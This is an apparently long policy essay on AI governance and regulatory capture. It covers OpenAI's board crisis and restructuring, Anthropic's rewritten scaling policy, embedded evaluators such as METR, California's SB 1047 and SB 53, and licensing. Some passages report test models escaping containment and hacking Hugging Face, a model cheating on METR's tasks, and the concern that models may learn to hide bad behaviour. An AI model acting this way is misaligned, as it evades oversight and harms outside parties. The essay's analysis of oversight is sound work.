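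On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

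OpenAI's directors never said that they fired Sam Altman to stop a dangerous product. A 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Trust and safety are hard to separate here, because Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The directors also explained themselves badly, and a better-prepared board might have won. Still, even with full legal control, they could not enforce their decision, because the staff and Microsoft could have left them in charge of a company with no employees.

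In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. This abolished the profit caps and made the business a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

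The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI is worth far more today than a claim on profits that nobody has made yet. But the profit caps were meant for the extreme case in which AI made OpenAI worth many trillions of dollars. The old rules would then have sent most of the excess to the nonprofit, but now private shareholders would keep most of it.

The attorneys general attached conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes to the Foundation's governance.

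These conditions are more specific than anything in the charter, and they give public officials a standing role, which should appeal to people who want public control. But most of the Foundation's directors could also sit on the company's board, leaving them to supervise themselves. The conditions required only two directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. The committee would also face the same staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023, though holding back one model is easier than dismissing a popular chief executive.

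Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has no nonprofit parent. Instead, it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and gained, in stages, the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The trust has not been through a public conflict like OpenAI's, so nobody knows how it would fare in one. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so it too ultimately depends on people with money at stake.

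### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply, or when it will stop, as its models grow more dangerous. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes wording that implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

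Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The table compares the original with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Subject | Original, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards fall behind** | Pause training of more powerful models | No general duty to pause; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
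| **Safeguards for future models** | Lists of required controls | A strong argument that the risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| **Preparing for the next level** | Define its tests before reaching it | No such duty (Anthropic dropped it in March 2025) |
| **Regular assessment** | Tests at least every three months | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of much more capable models |
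| **Changing the policy** | The board approves, after consulting the trust | The same |

The two situations in the first row are narrow. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong safety case or had lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic would delay until it could do so too. The most likely situation is a close race in which at least one rival is careless, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation.

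Some clauses are stronger than before. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports and show the full text to at least 200 employees. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, since April 2026 the trust can also demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy itself, so the trustees could not have vetoed the rewrite.

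Anthropic says it dropped its commitment to pause because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the company argues, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the commitment but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

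The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They accepted that people had easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Older versions of the policy did allow exceptions. For example, the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, but this was in a footnote that few readers would have taken into account.

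In the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such commitment by an AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little about the others, but that was also true when it made the promise in 2023. By its own account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, pausing alone while others raced ahead, when it changed the policy. It therefore gave up the promise because keeping it looked likely to hurt the company, which is when such a promise is supposed to work. The remaining defence is that the promise was badly designed and that a realistic one is better than one nobody would keep. That may be so, but anyone who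 relied on the first version had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

### The threshold arrives

The change soon had practical consequences. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the test is whether AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. That is a much harder test than doubling researchers' productivity.

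Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other sources of progress declined, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic reasons that such a trend need not lead to runaway acceleration, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Even so, Anthropic was still adjusting a test that it must itself pass as its models got close to the threshold.

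On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had looked at the models Anthropic had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

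The policy's 2025 versions required safeguards at a similar threshold, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not put them in place. The current policy commits Anthropic to measures such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work, and to outside review of its Risk Reports. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced states is now a recommendation for the industry. The clause about Anthropic being in the lead is unlikely to apply, because the company would need clear evidence that competitors such as OpenAI and Google were not about to catch up.

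Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. He proposes a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that the company believes in the idea.

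This counts against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business, since a company that stops releasing its best new models gives up sales. But it is a smaller step than the 2023 promise called for. A pause in general release still lets a company train models and use them for its own research, which is where the danger behind this threshold would arise. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it chooses.

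The policy's other new device, a public list of safety goals, has a similar limit. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that finds ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. That is real progress, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

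OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability. At "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

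In 2025, OpenAI kept, on paper, a duty to stop that Anthropic gave up the next year. But it also added an exception that lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must announce this publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Both companies wrote and apply their own rules, which let a competitor's behaviour weaken their promises.

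### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outsiders with access to the same information as a company could at least tell the public whether it is keeping its promises. For years, outsiders mostly tested finished models on terms that the developer set. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long the tasks take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR did not trust either figure.

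METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. A later model that seemed better behaved might be safer, or it might have learned to hide bad behaviour, and METR concluded that nobody could tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says they changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

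The new arrangements go further. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. AI companies also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced its own scheme, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

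The announcements compare this to banking, where US regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The terms in the table for METR come from Dmytro Syzov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which quotes Anthropic's announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who lets them in** | The company, by choice | The company, by choice | The law |
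| **Who publishes** | METR, without a company veto | The assessors | Usually nobody, since findings are confidential |
| **Company's hold over publication** | Can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Does not arise |
| **Power to order changes** | None | None | The regulator can issue orders and fines |

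METR's access resembles that of bank examiners, but it lacks their authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to stop a practice or remove the managers responsible. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this its main objection, because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Bank supervision also involves more people. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase, though the bank had far more employees than any AI company.

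One advantage METR has over a bank examiner is that it can tell the public what it finds. If Anthropic demands a redaction, METR may disclose that and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified. Authority also doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will prevent a failure. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it and had not forced it to act in time.

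How much METR can tell the public in practice is less certain. Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Readers still have to trust METR's conclusions, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

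METR's assessments are more credible than Anthropic's own only if METR is independent. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Other evaluators have commercial ties to Anthropic. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, has a partnership to bring Claude to business customers, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

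Gyges even says that the METR plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence for that is thin, since Amodei is also asking for a law that would require embedded evaluators and auditing. If Congress passes one, many of the practical details will already have been worked out under the voluntary scheme, and people who want proof before release could count the scheme as H2 plus. It would become H2 minus if companies began to cite their evaluators as a reason not to have a regulator.

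### When slowing down together may be illegal

Anthropic justified dropping its promise by arguing that companies have to act together, but competition law may prevent them from doing so. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

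US law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and good intentions are not usually a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts could reject a similar defence from AI companies that agreed to hold back their best models for safety's sake.

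The subscribers still have a hard case to make. They have to show that the companies actually agreed on something, and similar public statements are not enough. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, which covers a good deal of what the executives have said. A private understanding to delay particular models would be much riskier, and some of the preparation for one might be too. For example, Anthropic needs strong evidence about careful competitors' unreleased models and safeguards to use its clause about matching them, and companies that exchange such information invite suspicion.

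The threat of a lawsuit can therefore discourage cooperation even if these subscribers lose, and it can give a company that never wanted to slow down a respectable excuse. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations the government considers lawful, but customers could still sue.

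## AI safety institutes and laws inside the state

Unlike AI companies, governments can bind every developer at once, including the careless ones, without breaking competition law. People who want developers to prove their systems safe before release, or who want public control of AI, therefore tend to welcome a government taking up a safety idea. But governments are part of the first horizon too. They want economic growth from AI, buy it for their armed forces and try to outdo each other in it, so a safety idea inside a government has to compete with those aims for money and attention.

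The British and American safety institutes and California's two AI safety bills are useful cases because each has an earlier and a later version, so a critic who alleges capture can point to what the earlier version contained.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within a day of each other in November 2023, during the first international AI safety summit. The British one grew out of a £100 million government taskforce. The American one belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and voluntary standards, and Congress gave the safety institute up to $10 million for 2024. Both set out to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. In autumn 2024 they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

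Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release. An executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, months before the American institute changed its name.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change in February 2025 in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The US Department of Commerce announced the American change that June in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

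| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **New name** | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| **Kept** | Testing advanced models for serious risks | Voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| **Dropped** | Bias and freedom of speech | "Safety" as the stated purpose |
| **Added** | A criminal misuse team, and closer work with defence scientists | Assessing rival countries' AI, and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
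| **Power to stop a release** | None before or after | None before or after |

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But eWeek points out that its stated goal in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Dropping bias therefore narrowed the institute's remit, even if its staff had spent little time on the subject.

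Lutnick's reason was that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is a weak argument against the institute, because its standards had always been voluntary.

Critics in Britain told The Independent that the government was turning from safety to national security (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, thought the new partnership with defence scientists pointed towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025)). Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the American change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.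 But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, presented it as the same core mission under a new name.

The institutes' later work is better evidence than either side's description. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend and has little to do with fraud. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A real attack would be harder, because the test had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI had let the institute test the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The institute also concluded that the result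 supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's obligations under that rating still depend on a framework that OpenAI wrote and can amend.

The American institute published a comparison of US and Chinese models in September 2025. When tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The comparison was a proper safety test, but it was also good advertising for American products, and Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI.

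The British institute's name changed more than its function did, though it no longer works on bias. The American institute still tests companies' products, but it now also has to argue against foreign rules on those products. The British government has a milder version of this conflict of interest. The institute tests Anthropic's models, and the press release that announced its new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic on economic growth. There is no sign that this has softened the tests.

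Both institutes are still developing tests that a regulator would need, which matters to someone who wants proof before release. The institutes would clearly be H2 plus if a law gave those tests force. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Parliament has not passed any. Someone whose main concern is unfair decisions about jobs or benefits has a stronger case for calling the British change capture, since the government dropped that concern and kept the parts of AI safety that fitted its security policy.

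### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The table draws on *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that describes the earlier bill. It also draws on the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

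| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models trained with over 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, but most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Safety plan** | Required before training, with reasonable measures against critical harm | Developer must publish and follow a plan, but decides what is in it |
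| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| **Outside audits** | Required | Dropped |
| **Oversight** | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing agencies |
| **Data centres** | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | Dropped |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
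| **Maximum fine** | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks |
| **Public computing cluster** | Planned | Planned |

Legislators narrowed SB 1047 before it reached Newsom. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that amendments in August 2024 removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. The amendments also removed a planned regulatory division whose guidance Anthropic had found too inflexible, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

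In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was being used for something risky. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53.

Legislators also weakened that bill. The July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits from 2030. By September legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of their internal use of AI confidential. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that they made these changes "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law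 Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The official analyses do not identify which group wanted each cut, and not every change favored the industry. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final debate, quotes a letter from three business associations. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because a small company could also build a dangerous model. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

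Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote in its letter that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many competitors already followed. A critic could cite this as a clear example of H2 minus, since a law that requires what companies already do changes little on the day it takes effect. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

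SB 53 makes some of developers' safety promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework or makes misleading statements about it can be fined even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047's penalties applied only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is also at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while SB 1047's maximum started at about $10 million and rose with the cost of training.

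### The incident that SB 53 missed

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that none of this triggered SB 53, California's first AI safety law, and that OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the hack to be below the law's reporting threshold.

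Under the enacted text, a developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can also count, but only if it materially increases a catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft had also covered a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". Companies usually have to spend money to recover from a hack, so the draft would probably have covered this hack. That wording was gone by September, when the committee listed a narrower definition of incidents among the concessions to opponents.

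This is unusually good evidence of capture because it includes the wording that was removed, a real case in which that wording would have mattered, and the pressure under which legislators removed it. The practical loss was modest because incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests. With the earlier wording, officials would have received formal notice, but the public would have learned nothing new.

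In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI had opposed the law and was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the hack. The change would fill a real gap in the law, but it would put little burden on OpenAI, because it would require rivals to make a disclosure that OpenAI had already made.

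Other evidence on how SB 53 has worked is scarce. The first public summary of incident reports, which will be anonymised, is not due until January 2027. Enforcement also depends on money. The legislature's analysts expected the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to need perhaps a few million dollars a year. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late changes that narrowed who counts as a whistleblower. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

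*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that governments know too little to write good detailed rules, so the law should first make companies produce evidence that officials can check. The report also accepts that California needs stronger outside assessment and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California has already returned to one idea it dropped, independent audits of AI. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes laws that set standards for these audits.

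Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as having similar laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the law she signed in December 2025 was based on SB 53, and CalMatters (2025) reported that New York would rewrite most of it to match California's wording. The version the legislature had passed was stricter and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 therefore helped some states pass laws they might not otherwise have passed, but it also gave New York a reason to accept a weaker law.

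### Delay in Europe, new bills in Washington

A government can also postpone a law without changing its wording. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. A postponement for that reason differs from a cut, provided somebody finishes the standards. A second postponement after the standards were ready would be much stronger evidence of capture. The proposal left in place the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

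Members of Congress have proposed reviving powers that California gave up. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. If Congress passes disclosure rules but drops the power to block models, it will repeat what happened in California. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so even a weak federal law need not undo what the states have done.

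### What insiders say about industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

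| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting:** steering which problems officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| **Advocacy:** lobbying and similar work | 13 |
| **Academic capture:** influencing research and researchers | 10 |
| **Information management:** controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| **Status:** officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| **Media capture:** influencing news coverage | 7 |

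These numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel and do not measure how much influence it had. Seventeen experts are too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy, and some of them may compete with companies for officials' attention. Interviews also cannot show that a law would have turned out differently without the lobbying. The study is most useful as a list of channels to investigate, and California's bills provide documentary evidence that it lacks.

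SB 53 is particularly open to influence through the information companies provide, because it relies on them to assess their own risks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources and the industry knows far more than its regulators. Officials who realise how little they know then seek advice from companies with a stake in the outcome.

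People also move between the state and the AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 and co-wrote Carnegie's report on it, and he now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the report, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which gains his expertise. Neither move shows that either man changed his advice to suit a later employer. But while so few people understand the subject, the state and the companies will keep hiring from the same small group.

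### Should AI developers need a licence?

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. The MONITOR Act comes close to this. In May 2023 Altman himself told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to withdraw their licences.

Supporters of licensing want to reverse the burden of proof. SB 53 lets a company release a model and explain its reasoning at the same time, whereas a licence would require it to first convince a regulator who could refuse. Drug regulation shows that the power to refuse can work against a determined company. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval for thalidomide despite repeated pressure from the manufacturer. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere,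 but very few in the United States.

Airline regulation is the standard warning about licensing. From 1950 to 1974 the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. Even a fair licensing system favours large companies if compliance costs are fixed. A cost of $10 million a year would take 10 percent of revenue at a company earning $100 million, but 0.1 percent at one earning $10 billion. A high licensing threshold would exempt small developers until they tried to compete with the leaders. By then they would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, so the licence might not be their main obstacle.

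Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, opposes a central AI regulator partly because it would invite capture, which he says can happen without corruption. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. He expects pressure from other groups as well, such as lawyers, healthcare providers and universities, who might use the regulator to protect themselves from AI.

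California's experience gives some support to Ball's observation about lobbying. The companies and trade groups mostly sought lighter rules, and the final law exempts smaller developers from its main duties. But neither bill required a licence, and companies might behave differently once they had one to defend.

The best evidence that licensing was leading to public control would be the agency refusing one of the largest companies a licence, or delaying it for a long time, because of tests the company had not designed. Further evidence would be new developers regularly obtaining licences and the agency paying its own experts well enough to keep them. Evidence of entrenchment would be the agency approving nearly everything from the leading companies while smaller applicants waited or gave up, or established companies lobbying for requirements that only they could meet. A large company's support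 for licensing is poor evidence of either, because the company would have reason to support it whether it expected to control the regulator or sincerely wanted strict oversight.

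## Public participation in decisions about AI

A licensing agency would give officials more power over AI companies, but it would not necessarily give ordinary people any. People who hope for a third horizon of democratic, dispersed control of AI also want the public to have a say. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and the governments of Taiwan and California have all run experiments in public participation. The number of participants is a poor measure of how much power they had.

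### From being consulted to being in charge

"Democratic control" can mean several things. Suppose a school wants parents to have a say over its lunches. It could consult them about the menu. It could let them set the agenda, so that they can bring up the cost even if the head teacher only wanted to discuss the menu. It could let them choose the caterer. Or it could let them vote out the governors in charge of the school.

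*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) set out the best-known scale of public participation, with eight rungs in three groups. Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in its programme for poor city neighbourhoods.

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for the group | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| **1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy** | Nonparticipation | Nothing, since the aim is to educate them or win their support |
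| **3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation** | Tokenism | Listen, speak and, on rung 5, advise, while the powerful still decide |
| **6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control** | Citizen power | Negotiate, hold most of the seats, or run things themselves |

Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim they considered every side, while only some sides benefit. In her view, such participation maintains the status quo, which is close to a definition of H2 minus.

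The ladder mostly ranks processes by who decides, so a process can rank high even if the participants had no say in the agenda. Parents with complete control over a minor choice, such as the color of the napkins, would be on the top rung. It therefore helps to ask who chose the question, whether the result bound anyone, and who could end the process.

### OpenAI's grants and what followed

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design and test a democratic way to decide how AI systems should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by October. Teams could write their own questions or use those suggested in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice or offer emotional support. The grants covered only the behaviour of models, which OpenAI could easily vary and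 test. They did not cover AI's economic impact or how to share its benefits, although OpenAI acknowledged that a democratic process could address those too.

OpenAI said that the results would not be binding, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than finding better ways to reach them. Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

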